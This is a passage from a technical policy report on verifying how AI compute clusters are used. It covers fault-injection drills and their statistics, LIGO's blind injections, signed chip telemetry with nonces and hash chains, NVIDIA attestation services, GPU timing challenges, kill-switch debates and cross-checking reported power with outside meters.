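In one test, the team used a network card's error-injection settings to make it produce transmission errors that it could not correct. The error rate stayed below the level at which the card's firmware writes a log entry, so the fault did not appear in the event log of the server's management controller. The health checker, which tracks each error counter over time, flagged the card when the counter passed its acceptable limit. An auditor would have needed to check both the event log and the health checker to learn that monitoring had caught the fault and that firmware reporting had failed.

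In another test, the team reconfigured a pin on a control chip on the circuit board so that it signalled a power fault on a network card. The event log contained only old entries from server startup. The health checker also flagged nothing, because the fault made sensors disappear and the checker examines only sensors that return readable data. Some drills should therefore remove telemetry instead of adding errors to it. Counting the readings that each poll returns is one way to catch missing sensors.

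To test environmental alarms, the team sent simulated coolant-leak and GPU-overheating signals to the program that gathers signals from across the system. The program received both but treated them as unrelated and recommended two urgent repairs, although a leak can cause overheating. Because the team injected the signals partway through the monitoring chain, this test is weaker evidence than the other three and doesn't show whether a real sensor would have reported a leak.

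Finally, the team lowered a temperature threshold in the management controller, which then reported a critical temperature although the actual reading was normal. The next program in the chain accepted the false alarm and passed it on without comparing it with the live sensor.

### How many drills are enough

The arithmetic for random polls also works for drills. If the monitoring misses a share m of faults, n independent drills all pass with probability (1 − m)^n. After n clean drills, the upper bound on the miss rate, with 95% confidence, is therefore about

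m ≈ 3/n

unless n is small. With 60 clean drills the bound is about 5%. The exact minimum for supporting a detection rate of at least 95% is 59 drills, because 0.95^59 is 0.048 and 0.95^58 is 0.051.

One miss raises the number of drills needed for 95% from 59 to 93, and two misses raise it to 124. The auditor has to set the stopping rule before starting, because stopping whenever the results look good makes a weak alarm more likely to pass. If the operator repairs the alarm after a miss, the count starts again, because the earlier drills tested a different system.

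Small samples are weak evidence that a map is correct. A result of four out of four, as on Gamma, is compatible with a map in which up to 53% of the paths are wrong. Even that figure assumes that the team chose the four at random, which it did not.

The rule also assumes that the drills resemble the faults that will occur, and this is the assumption that usually fails. On Lablup's cluster, 11 of 21 failures produced no Xid error. An auditor could inject 59 Xid errors there, see 59 alarms and still have no evidence that the alarms would detect failures like those 11. Yu and colleagues found similar mismatches between the faults that injection tools can simulate and the failures that occur in real AI systems.

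Mixing fault types helps, but the result then applies only to that mixture. If the 59 drills cover ten types, each type gets about six, and six drills without a miss are still consistent with a miss rate as high as 39% for that type. If one type accounts for most real failures, the overall miss rate depends mainly on that type, which was tested only about six times.

Repeating a drill adds less evidence than it appears to. Dunlavy and colleagues reran a sample of their bit flips, and the outcome changed in only 1.42% of cases, so injecting the same fault into the same program 59 times is close to running a single test. The drills need to vary in chip, server, workload, time of day and fault. Their results also go out of date, because a firmware update can change which faults produce a report. Kulkarni and colleagues advise rebuilding their map regularly from the latest 12 months of tickets,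 and an auditor should also update a set of drills regularly.

The rule also fails if the operator knows when and where the drills will take place.

### What drills cost

Kulkarni and colleagues estimate, from practitioners' experience, that testing one layer takes one technician 15 to 30 minutes, while a test across all four takes two technicians 90 to 120 minutes. If a single-layer test counts as one unit of effort, their simulated campaigns took 37 to 60 units, compared with 233 to 459 for the existing plans. Staff time is therefore not the main obstacle. The team could not take production platforms offline for new tests, and ran its physical tests on a platform still in preparation.

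Drills waste computing time by interrupting jobs. On Lablup's 504 GPUs, a drill that kills the run at a random moment would waste an average of 1.1 hours of work (half the usual interval between saves) plus half an hour of reloading, or roughly 800 chip-hours. Doing this 59 times would use about four days of the whole cluster's time, 7% of the 55 days that Lablup studied. Operators can reduce the waste by running drills just after a save, which makes the timing predictable, or on servers waiting for repair, which are unrepresentative of the cluster.

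Software injection is much cheaper, but it has risks. NVIDIA warns that injected values reach health checks, diagnostics and monitoring agents, and advises enabling injection only on an isolated development or test machine. On AMD's system, the scheduler will avoid a healthy GPU until someone clears the false error. Automatic repair software may also act on the error. A false count of 99,999 in the database would spoil later comparisons between error totals and event logs unless someone marks it as false.

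LIGO, an American observatory that detects gravitational waves (faint distortions of space), offers a sensible compromise between physical and data-only tests. It tests its detectors by physically moving their mirrors to imitate a wave, and tests its analysis by adding simulated waves to the recorded data. According to *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker et al., 2016), LIGO runs the data-only tests in large numbers for its statistics and uses the physical tests to validate them. An auditor of a cluster could do the same with, say, ten physical faults and 300 false readings. If all of them raise alarms, the auditor can be 95% confident that the miss rate for the software links is below about 1%. For the sensor and firmware links, which only the ten physical faults test, the bound is about 26%.

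To match detections to simulated signals, LIGO's analysts discard any detection within a quarter of a second of a real candidate, then pair each remaining detection with the simulated signal closest in time, according to *Compact Binary Coalescence Sensitivity Estimates with Injection Campaigns* (2025). A cluster drill needs a similar time window for matching alarms to injected faults, wide enough to allow for differences between clocks but narrow enough to exclude an unrelated alarm an hour later.

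### Announced and blind drills

An announced drill tests the equipment, but it provides little evidence of whether the engineer on call would believe an alarm at 3 a.m. or whether anyone would report it to a regulator. Testing those responses requires that the staff not know it is a drill.

LIGO ran thousands of scheduled, catalogued injections and a small number of blind ones (*The LIGO Open Science Center*, 2014). Weiss (2007) set out the plan for the blind ones in LIGO's *Blind Injection* slides. A small committee would choose the signals at random, and the number of injections would follow a Poisson distribution with an average of one, giving a 37% chance of none, 37% of one and 18% of two. Analysts could therefore conclude nothing from a quiet period, and those who had already found one injection could not assume it was the last.

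The best-known case is from 2010, before anyone had directly detected a gravitational wave. According to LIGO's account, the analysts agreed in advance that a few colleagues might secretly insert any number of signals into the data, including none, and leave the details in an envelope until the searches were complete. On 16 September a strong signal appeared. The scientists on duty recognised it within a minute or so and alerted partner telescopes, which photographed the part of the sky it seemed to come from.

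The analysts then had to work out how often noise alone would produce a signal this strong. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes how they shifted one detector's data against the other's in five-second steps, so that any match had to be an accident. This gave them the equivalent of 200,000 years of data without real signals. They found five accidental matches at least as strong, or one in 40,000 years. Because they had in effect searched in six different ways, they divided the 40,000 years by six and reported one false alarm in about 7,000 years.

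All five matches paired the suspicious signal in one detector with noise in the other. When the analysts left out the few seconds around the signal, they found no matches. An artificial signal can therefore distort the estimated false-alarm rate, so an auditor should remove injected faults from the data before calculating it.

The collaboration wrote a paper announcing the discovery, an independent committee reviewed it, and the members voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient. On 14 March 2011 they opened the envelope in front of about 300 people and learned that the signal had been injected as a test.

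The drill tested the detectors, software, people on duty, partners and review committee together, and it found problems that an announced test might have missed. Hayama (2011) reports that a second search, designed for short bursts of any shape, estimated a false alarm rate of one every 3.27 years for the same event. Its threshold was one every eight years, so the event did not count as a detection. As with the network fault on Gamma, one detection method caught the event and another missed it. The drill itself also had errors, because the team had used old software with two bugs. These made a neutron star and a black hole look like two black holes and put the source in the wrong part of the sky. If nobody had opened the envelope, the analysts could not have learned that these errors came from the test.

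*Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) describes a blind drill in 2007 that went less well. The injected signal arrived while earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking one detector, and a filter for noisy periods removed it from the main list of events. The analysts had planned to search the filtered periods afterwards, but the organisers revealed the answer first. The later search found the signal, but the test was no longer blind. Similarly, operators often silence alerts during maintenance. If a drill falls in such a period, the organisers should keep it secret until staff have finished all their usual checks.

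Blind drills can also teach people to ignore alarms. Slides from LIGO (2017) describe the temptation to decide that an event was probably a test and get some sleep. According to the slides, the fake signals also reduced bias, because they gave believers and sceptics alike a reason to doubt their first reaction. In 2010, LIGO responded to the temptation by acting as if every signal were real. Under a similar rule on a cluster, only the organiser could call off the response, even if an engineer suspected a drill. Biwer and colleagues write that LIGO made no blind injections in its upgraded detectors' first run, when the first real detections came, and had no plans for more.

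### Who should hold the injection key

Whoever runs a drill must be able to inject a fault and keep its timing secret. At LIGO a small committee could do both, and the plan was to give the laboratory's director the times and details. The injected signals also left a trace in a recorded data channel, and Weiss's plan relied on an honour system to stop analysts from looking at it. An honour system was reasonable among colleagues who all wanted the test to succeed, but a cluster's operator may want it to fail.

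If the operator injects the faults and knows in advance when and where they will occur, drills can find accidental failures but not deception, because the operator can repair the alarm beforehand or pick the healthiest servers. If the verifier chooses and injects the faults instead, the access it needs would also let it damage the operator's records or stop its jobs, so most operators would refuse.

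DCGM's design rules out much of this anyway. A remote user can't enable injection, because it requires changing a setting on the server and starting or restarting the host engine. A verifier who asks for this on a production server reveals the drill in advance. Leaving the setting on permanently would keep the drill secret, but NVIDIA warns against this because any program able to connect could then inject values.

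The verifier draws up a random list of times, chips and faults, and gives the operator a hash of it, the kind of fingerprint that Shavit's scheme uses for model weights. A few named people at the operator receive each instruction minutes before they carry it out. When all the scoring is finished, the verifier publishes the list, and the hash proves that nobody altered it. The operator also can't explain away a real event as a drill, since only events on the list count. The method still depends on those few people keeping quiet. Drills that need no help from the operator work better against a dishonest one. For example, an inspector can unplug a cable on a chip of their choice and time how long the report takes to arrive.

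Someone also has to keep the list of injected faults permanently. Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026), in *GW070605*, reanalysed LIGO's data from 2005 to 2010 with modern software and found what looked like two neutron stars merging on 5 June 2007. They estimated that noise would produce a signal this strong less than once in a billion years. But the recordings of the device that moves the mirrors showed the same signal, so it had been injected as a test. Neither the public list of injections nor LIGO's internal records mentioned it, and the analysts needed non-public data to confirm that it was a test. GWOSC's *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections* is a better model, because it lists the times of the planned tests, the blind tests and their rehearsals in the 2009–2010 run. On a cluster, a forgotten test could look like an unreported failure or, worse, an undeclared job.

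Between drills, the auditor should check that injection is off. An older version of NVIDIA's *Error Injection* listed no step for enabling injection, so servers with old software may accept false values even if nobody has changed a setting. Even on current versions, the setting does not cover DCGM's commands for pausing and resuming telemetry, which an auditor can use to test alarms for missing data but an operator can also use to create gaps in the data outside drills.

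## Forged and replayed telemetry, and signing it at the chip

Polls and drills can find a broken alarm, but they are weak against an operator who controls the software that reads the counters, because that software also produces the responses.

The risk from forged or replayed telemetry depends on who is being inspected. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), which uses nine NVML counters to recognise training, distinguishes two cases. A customer who rents GPUs from a cloud company controls only its own programs, so the company can read the counters without the customer's help. A regulator has no such independent access when the operator owns the hardware.

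Such an operator could falsify the record by inventing values that no sensor produced, replaying genuine earlier readings as current, or withholding readings from the verifier. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) states that whoever controls the server can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even NVIDIA's H100 has no sealed log.

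Plausibility checks work best against invented values, because a forger has to keep nine counters consistent with one another. For example, a chip that reports full power at room temperature would look suspicious. Replayed readings pass these checks because they were accurate when the chip first produced them. Heartbeats and message numbers expose withheld readings only if the operator can't renumber the messages.

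### Protecting a reading on its way to the verifier

Rahman and Tajdari list what a monitoring system needs before a regulator can rely on its readings. Their classifier's 98.2% accuracy assumes that all these requirements are met.

The first requirement is a protected path from the sensor to the program that reads it, so that the operator's software can't overwrite the values. Rahman and Tajdari suggest a protected area at the edge of the GPU's firmware, or firmware that the chip verifies at startup. Without a protected path, a signature would certify whatever number the operator's software supplied.

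The chip signs the reading with a private key that never leaves it. The manufacturer issues a certificate with the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but making one requires the private key. If somebody changes a single digit of the reading before it reaches the verifier, the check fails.

A signature doesn't show when the chip made it, so an old signed reading would still pass. The verifier therefore sends the chip a new random number, called a nonce, and the chip includes it in the data it signs. A reading signed before the verifier chose the nonce can't contain it.

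The last requirement is a verified start-up of the monitoring program. Each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before starting it, beginning with code that nobody can change after manufacture. The chip then signs the hashes, and the verifier compares them with those of the approved versions. Rahman and Tajdari would include the classifier in these checks, because an altered classifier could label everything as permitted work even if every reading was genuine.

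Signing telemetry doesn't force an operator to send it, so the verifier needs a rule for missing reports that allows for genuine failures. Lablup found 21 failures in 55 days on 504 GPUs. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have seven or eight a day, and some of them would stop a GPU from reporting. A verifier could tolerate a few missing reports but ask to inspect any chip that stopped reporting for more than a day, or investigate if many more chips stopped reporting than the usual failure rate would explain.

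### One challenge and its answer

Say the verifier wants a reading from GPU 5 on server 212 at 14:00.

1. The verifier draws a random 128-bit number, R, sends it to the GPU's monitoring program and starts a clock.
2. The program reads the power draw, 612 W, and the running total of energy used, 4,310.065 kWh.
3. It writes a message containing the GPU's serial number, R, the message number (8,841), the two readings and the hash of its own code.
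4. The chip signs the message and sends it back, and it arrives 0.4 seconds after the clock started.

The verifier checks the certificate and the signature, confirms that R is the number it sent, and looks up the code's hash in a list of approved versions. It also checks that the message number follows the last one and that the reply met the deadline, say five seconds. Then it compares the energy total with the one from 13:00, which was 4,309.465 kWh. The GPU used 0.6 kWh in the hour, an average of 600 W, so a reading of 612 W is plausible.

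| What reaches the verifier | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| A reading that somebody changed after signing | Signature |
| A genuine reply from yesterday | Random number |
| A genuine reply from a different GPU | Serial number |
| A reply from an unapproved version of the program | Hash of the code |
| Nothing | Deadline |

The random number has to be unpredictable as well as new. If the verifier used the date and time instead, a chip could sign its reply in advance. With 128 random bits, the chance that a particular old reply contains the right number is about one in 3 × 10^38.

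Challenging every chip every second would be wasteful. On 10,000 GPUs it would take 864 million signatures a day. Instead, the monitoring program can take a reading each second and link it to the earlier ones by computing

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the new reading, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function. Once an hour the verifier sends a challenge, and the chip signs only the latest hash. This takes 240,000 signatures a day. The operator can deliver the 3,600 readings later, and the verifier recomputes the hashes. If anyone has altered or removed a reading, the final hash won't match.

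If each hour's chain starts from the previous challenge's random number, the verifier also knows that the chip recorded all 3,600 readings between the two challenges. The chain fixes their order, but their exact times depend on the chip's own clock. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists clocks, secure meters and counters that can only go up among the components that chips might need for such schemes.

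### What a valid signature proves

If every check passes, the verifier knows that something holding GPU 5's key signed these numbers after the verifier sent R, and that the chip started with approved software. The numbers may still be wrong, because a reading from a faulty sensor gets an equally valid signature. The signature also doesn't show what the chip was computing at 612 W.

Attestation also provides evidence about software only at start-up. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes it as measuring the software loaded at launch, so the measurement stays the same if somebody later takes control of an approved program through a bug.

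A signature made with GPU 5's key shows that a report came from GPU 5 only if nobody has copied the key. O'Gara and colleagues list copied keys among the ways physical tampering could produce false reports. They distinguish several levels of protection. A tamper-resistant chip makes an attack too expensive for some attackers but not all. On a tamper-evident chip, an attack may succeed, but an inspector can see the damage quickly and cheaply. A tamper-respondent chip reacts to an attack, for example by deleting its keys when someone opens the enclosure. Shavit's inspections of randomly chosen chips require only tamper evidence, provided the damage can't be repaired before the inspector arrives.

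O'Gara and colleagues describe one design that derives the key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes those variations, so the chip can no longer produce the key. This protection works even without power. But engineers developed most of these protections for smart cards and other small devices. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure must let the heat out, and staff must be able to replace failed parts.

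False alarms could also interrupt training runs if they deleted keys or disabled chips. If each chip's enclosure wrongly detected tampering once every ten years on average, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have nearly three false alarms a day. O'Gara and colleagues therefore expect operators to accept such enclosures only if they prove highly reliable.

### What NVIDIA's chips and services offer now

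NVIDIA's newer data-centre GPUs already do part of this. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes their attestation as an identity fixed in the hardware plus signed measurements of firmware and configuration. This attestation is part of confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data secret from the company hosting it. The server's processor and the GPU each produce a signed report, and the GPU releases the keys for encrypted communication only after both reports pass. In *C8s* (2026), a design for running whole clusters this way, the processor's report also covers the operating system and the customer's program, and no software on the host can forge it.

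A verifier could build on this by having the operator run an approved collector inside the protected environment. The report would then show that nobody had replaced the collector with another program. The collector would still depend on the GPU's firmware for its readings, and Monfared and colleagues note that this firmware is closed to outsiders. They also cite researchers who broke confidential computing's protections at low cost, and write that NVIDIA explicitly excludes advanced physical attacks from what the feature defends against. A hospital that rents GPUs can probably accept that risk, but a verifier has to assume that the likely attacker is the operator, who has physical access to the hardware.

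NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, uses the same attestation. NVIDIA announced it in December 2025 as optional software that customers install themselves, and it is now generally available. A small open-source program on each server sends readings of power, temperature, utilisation and errors to NVIDIA's cloud. Separately, the GPU signs evidence about its firmware and configuration, and an NVIDIA service compares this evidence with reference values produced when NVIDIA built the firmware. The check runs daily or on demand and returns a pass or a fail. NVIDIA says the check works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

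The signature therefore covers the firmware's identity. The power and utilisation readings reach NVIDIA through the program on the server, which the operator runs, and NVIDIA mentions no signature on them. The daily check shows the chip's state only at the time it ran.

NVIDIA also designed the service for operators. Its *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* explains how customers enrol their servers, mute an alert across the whole fleet and set how long the service keeps their data (365 days by default). These options are sensible for a maintenance team, but a regulator relying on the service would need its own access to the data and a record of every muted alert, and would have to compare the enrolled servers with purchase records.

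On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence, so that customers can prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as the single operator has in Shavit's first example. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what the penalties are.

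The location check estimates where a chip is from the timing of its communication with NVIDIA's servers. An NVIDIA official quoted in The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* said it is about as precise as other internet-based services. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request must come from a chip less than about 1,000 km away. An operator can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster, so a quick reply is strong evidence that a chip is near, while a slow one is only weak evidence that it is far away.

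In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) calls the existing tools a patchwork and proposes extending them to a whole data centre, with tamper-evident cameras and verifiable records of who entered. Some of the technology still has to be developed, but Aarne considers the lack of standards just as important. A law can't require "signed telemetry", for example, until someone has specified which readings the chip signs, how often, and who may check them.

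### Timing a GPU that nobody trusts

Monfared and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that both the server and the GPU may be lying. Their verifier ignores the counters. It sends the GPU a task that depends on a fresh random number, checks the answer and measures how long it took. If the answer is late, something else may have been using the chip, or the chip may have passed the task to another machine. They built four such tests:

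| Test | What the GPU does | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Search puzzle | Tries inputs until one has a hash below a target | Other work using the cores and memory |
| Sequential puzzle | Squares a large number repeatedly, each step needing the last result | Other work on the general-purpose cores |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiplies large matrices | Other work on the tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in AI models |
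| Memory test | Hashes random data that the verifier stored in its memory earlier | Moving that data out of the GPU's memory |

The search puzzle is simple, but getting a verdict from it is slow because solving times vary widely. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a solution takes 1/p attempts on average. The times follow an exponential distribution, which the team confirmed with 1,000 solutions on a T4, an older NVIDIA GPU. The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, so averaging n puzzles leaves a relative uncertainty of about 1/√n. A verifier would need about 100 puzzles to know the average time to within 10%. The sequential puzzle's times varied much less.

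The team then ran the puzzles while the GPU was running language models. On the T4, a model that took up 9 GB of memory delayed the search puzzle more than a 2 GB model did. On an H100, larger models also caused longer delays in the matrix puzzle, which multiplied matrices with 32,768 rows and columns.

The memory test gave the clearest result. The verifier fills part of the GPU's memory with random data, which can't be compressed, and later sends a random number. The GPU must hash the data together with that number. If the data is still in the GPU's own memory, this is quick. If the operator has moved it to the server's main memory to make room for something else, it has to come back over a slower connection, and the extra delay is roughly

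ΔT ≈ S/B

where S is the amount of data and B is the connection's speed. Fetching 20 GB at 50 GB per second, for example, takes 0.4 seconds. With 60 GB of data on an H100, the team ran 550 tests and measured a gap of more than 350 milliseconds between data in the GPU's memory and data outside it. The two cases remained distinguishable when the challenges came over a network. When the team also ran a model with 72 billion parameters, the model and the data did not both fit, part of the data spilled into the server's memory, and the delay increased visibly.

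Smaller models left the verifier's data in place. The data fills 60 GB of an H100's 80 GB, so a model that fits in the remaining 20 GB would not trigger this test. An honest operator also loses the use of those 60 GB. The test therefore seems best suited to chips that the operator has declared idle, where the memory is not needed and any large model would be a violation.

Monfared and colleagues also measured how each test affected power use and the speed of a running language model over ten minutes. The three puzzles, which run continuously, noticeably increased power use and slowed the model. The memory test had a negligible effect on both because it ran only at random moments, with waits of zero to 120 seconds.

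They did not set thresholds for a late answer or estimate how often the tests would raise false alarms. The clean separation in 550 tests is encouraging, but by the rule used for drills, that many tests can't establish an error rate below about 0.5%, even if none produced an error. With an average wait of one minute, each chip would face 1,440 challenges a day, and a cluster of 10,000 chips would face 14.4 million. At an error rate of 0.5%, the verifier would misjudge about 72,000 answers a day. It would need a far lower error rate or a rule that required several late answers in a row before raising an alarm.

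The experiments also don't show that the tests can recognise training. The competing jobs were all language models answering prompts, and a late answer shows only that the chip was busy. The team proposes checking that the work ran on the right type of GPU from small rounding differences, which are the same on every GPU of one type but differ between types. A second GPU of the same type could still answer in place of the first. To address this, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* identifies individual GPUs by their timing differences and combines this with network evidence that can contradict a false claim about location.

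Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as statistical evidence that could complement attestation, not as cryptographic proof. There is good reason to use both, because they fail in different circumstances. For example, copying a chip's key would defeat attestation but would not make a busy GPU respond faster.

### Whether reporting becomes remote control

O'Gara and colleagues use the term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" for functions built securely into AI hardware to support rules about its use. Some only report information, such as a chip's location or how much computing it has done. Others enforce rules. Offline licensing, for example, lets a chip work only while it has a valid licence. Much of the opposition to these mechanisms comes from a fear that the ones that only report will turn into ones that enforce.

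In August 2025, NVIDIA said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), it argued that these would give hackers a way in. O'Gara and colleagues cite the Clipper chip of the 1990s as a precedent. The US National Security Agency designed it so that government agencies could listen to encrypted calls, but worries about privacy and about weaknesses in the technology kept it from wide adoption. O'Gara and colleagues add that a central agency able to disable chips could abuse that power, and that attackers would have a strong motive to break into the agency.

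In principle, a chip that only accepts a random number and returns signed readings has no command that would stop it working. NVIDIA makes a similar point about Fleet Intelligence, which TechSpot reports can't disable a GPU or change its behaviour remotely. But firmware is what limits the chip to reporting, and whoever can sign a firmware update could later add a command to disable the chip. NVIDIA already signs the firmware for its chips, so a signed meter would give it little new power. There is more reason to worry if a government gains a say over what those updates contain.

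The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are, through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders approved attaching the act to the annual defence bill in early December 2026, but Congress had not yet passed that bill. The act would not allow anyone to switch a chip off. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, one of the act's House sponsors, plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting.

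People also disagree about whether the milder version is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Both statements could be true, since reporting a location is much easier than protecting the report against an owner with a well-equipped laboratory.

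In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects that the March 2026 text lists "periodic" inspections as one acceptable method but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. The EPA's six-day calendar shows the risk of predictable inspections.

Telemetry can also leak trade secrets. Rahman and Tajdari call their nine counters privacy-preserving because the counters contain no model weights, data or code. They also cite researchers who worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. One power reading a second reveals far less than that, but a verifier who asks for faster sampling to detect training may also learn more about the model. Running the classifier inside the chip's protected area and sending out only its result would reduce the leak, but the verifier would then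 depend even more on the chip.

All these schemes rely on whoever issues the chips' certificates. When a US regulator checks a company that uses NVIDIA's chips, NVIDIA can act as a third party, though it sells to the company under inspection. A rival state has less reason to trust a US manufacturer's certificates, and may suspect that the chips also report on that state's military work. Companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are also designing their own AI chips. If one of them runs a cluster of its own chips, it issues the certificates for its own inspection, so a signature adds no assurance beyond the company's own claims.

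## Checking reported power and compute with outside meters

A meter on a power cable doesn't depend on the chip's maker or its certificates. The verifier can buy, install and seal the meter, and the operator's software never handles the reading. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five would monitor power consumption to find hidden facilities, and four would use sensors outside the chip to check what known facilities are doing.

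A verifier can fairly easily use a meter to check the power readings that GPUs report. Every operation uses energy, so meter readings also give some indication of how much computing took place, but that inference is much weaker.

### How accurate a GPU's own reading is

Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-Time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs from 12 generations, up to the H100. They had physical access to about 20 of the cards, so they could place a meter between the power supply and each of these. The meter recorded current and voltage 5,000 times a second, but it missed one small supply line and could read up to 10 W low. They also wrote a test program that switches a GPU between heavy work and rest at chosen intervals, so they knew the shape of the true power curve even on cards without a meter.

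Under a steady load, the GPU's reading rose almost linearly with the meter's, but the slope wasn't exactly 1, so the error was roughly proportional to the power. It was usually within ±5%, or ±35 W on an H100 drawing 700 W, while NVIDIA's documentation listed ±5 W. The error probably comes from the small resistors the card uses to sense current, because their resistance varies from part to part.

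The errors showed no pattern by model or manufacturer, so an auditor can't look up a correction. But each card's line is so straight that the auditor can measure the card once against an outside meter and use the result to correct its later readings, which would remove nearly all of the error.

Across a cluster, the errors may partly cancel. If they are independent and as often high as low, the total for 10,000 cards would typically be off by only about 0.03%, so a 2% gap between that total and a meter would need another explanation. However, the two cards in the detailed energy tests, an RTX 3090 and an A100, both read about 5% low. An auditor should check a sample of cards before assuming that errors cancel.

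### Readings that cover a quarter of the time

Yang and colleagues found that the power reading on the A100 and H100 updates every 100 milliseconds but averages the GPU's power draw over only 25 of them. The reading therefore does not reflect power drawn during the other 75 milliseconds.

They found this by running a load that switched on and off about once every 100 milliseconds. A reading that covered the whole interval should have stayed flat, halfway between the high and low levels. It did on an RTX 3090, but on an A100 it swung up and down. The team then calculated that a 25-millisecond averaging window would best reproduce the reported values. Older Volta and Pascal chips average only 10 of every 20 milliseconds.

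If a GPU repeatedly draws 700 W for 25 milliseconds and then 100 W for 75 milliseconds, its average draw is 250 W, but the reading could be anything from 100 to 700 W, depending on how the cycle lines up with the sampling window. In one real case, a 325-millisecond program produced readings between 80 W and 200 W on the same A100.

Yang and colleagues propose a procedure for measuring a program's energy despite these gaps:

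1. Run the program 32 times in a row, or for at least five seconds.
2. On chips with gaps, insert eight short pauses, so that the sensor's window falls on different parts of the program.
3. Repeat the whole test four times, with random delays in between.
4. Discard the readings from the start, while the average is still catching up, and shift the rest earlier to match the GPU's activity.

This procedure cut the average energy error across nine workloads from 39% to 5%, which is about the sensor's own tolerance. An auditor can use it on a test workload but not on the operator's training run, because no operator will let an auditor insert pauses into the run. A long run needs the procedure less, because its steps last about a second and are rarely synchronised with the sensor. Over several hours, the sensor's measurement windows should therefore fall on every part of the step.

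Driver updates have also changed what the power reading measures. Drivers before March 2023 offered a single reading, which on most cards of the A100's generation was an average over the past second (the A100 itself kept its 25-millisecond average). Version 530 shortened the one-second average to 100 milliseconds. Later drivers went back to one second by default and added a separate "instant" reading. On an H100 with a recent driver, the default reading covers the past second, while the instant one measures power only a quarter of the time. On the GH200, which combines a GPU with an ordinary processor, the instant reading includes the processor's power. An auditor comparing readings from two servers therefore needs to know each server's driver version and which reading its collector used.

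### What newer measurements add

van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues (2025), in *PowerSensor3*, built an open-source meter for plug-in cards that takes 20,000 samples a second. Its parts cost less than €100, and its average reading moved by no more than 0.09 W in 50 hours of testing. When the team compared it with an RTX 4000 Ada, NVML's instant reading followed the real power reasonably well but missed short dips, because it still updated only about ten times a second. The one-second average was useless for measuring a two-second program. An AMD W7700's built-in readings matched the meter closely, so these problems aren't common to all GPUs.

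Collection software can add errors of its own. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, trained 500 small neural networks on one GPU in a four-H100 server and measured the whole server with a calibrated laboratory meter. They compared energy per epoch, meaning one pass through the training data. The figures from nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's command-line tool, had a correlation of only 0.64 with the meter's. In 39% of epochs the tool had returned ten readings or fewer, when about 118 were due. A smaller follow-up read the same sensor directly through NVML, and the correlation rose to 0.99. (A high correlation doesn't prove accuracy, since a sensor that always reads 5% low correlates perfectly.)

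Many researchers now use NVML's running total of energy instead of power samples. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) takes the difference between two readings of this total, because one-second averages can't resolve short bursts of work. But *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) reports that most workstation and consumer cards lack this total, though data-centre GPUs have it, and that nvidia-smi's list of fields was wrong about one server card. The paper's software records where every energy figure came from and never accepts a zero as a measurement. A verifier could adopt both rules.

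### Where to put the meter

Meters can be placed at several points between the grid and the chip. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes these points at a 150 MW Meta site with about 83,000 GB200 GPUs. Each main switchboard takes power from the grid and supplies up to about 2.7 MW of computing equipment. Smaller switchboards pass the power to panels rated at 197.5 kW, and each panel feeds a few racks of 36 GPUs each.

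The further a meter is from the chips, the more GPUs fit inside its margin of error. If every meter were accurate to 1% and a GPU drew about 1 kW, the margins would be:

| Position of the meter | Load behind it | GPUs equal to a 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU's supply | 1 kW | 0.01 |
| One rack | 49 kW | 0.5 |
| One panel | 197.5 kW | 2 |
| One main switchboard | 2.7 MW | 27 |
| The whole site | 150 MW | 1,500 |

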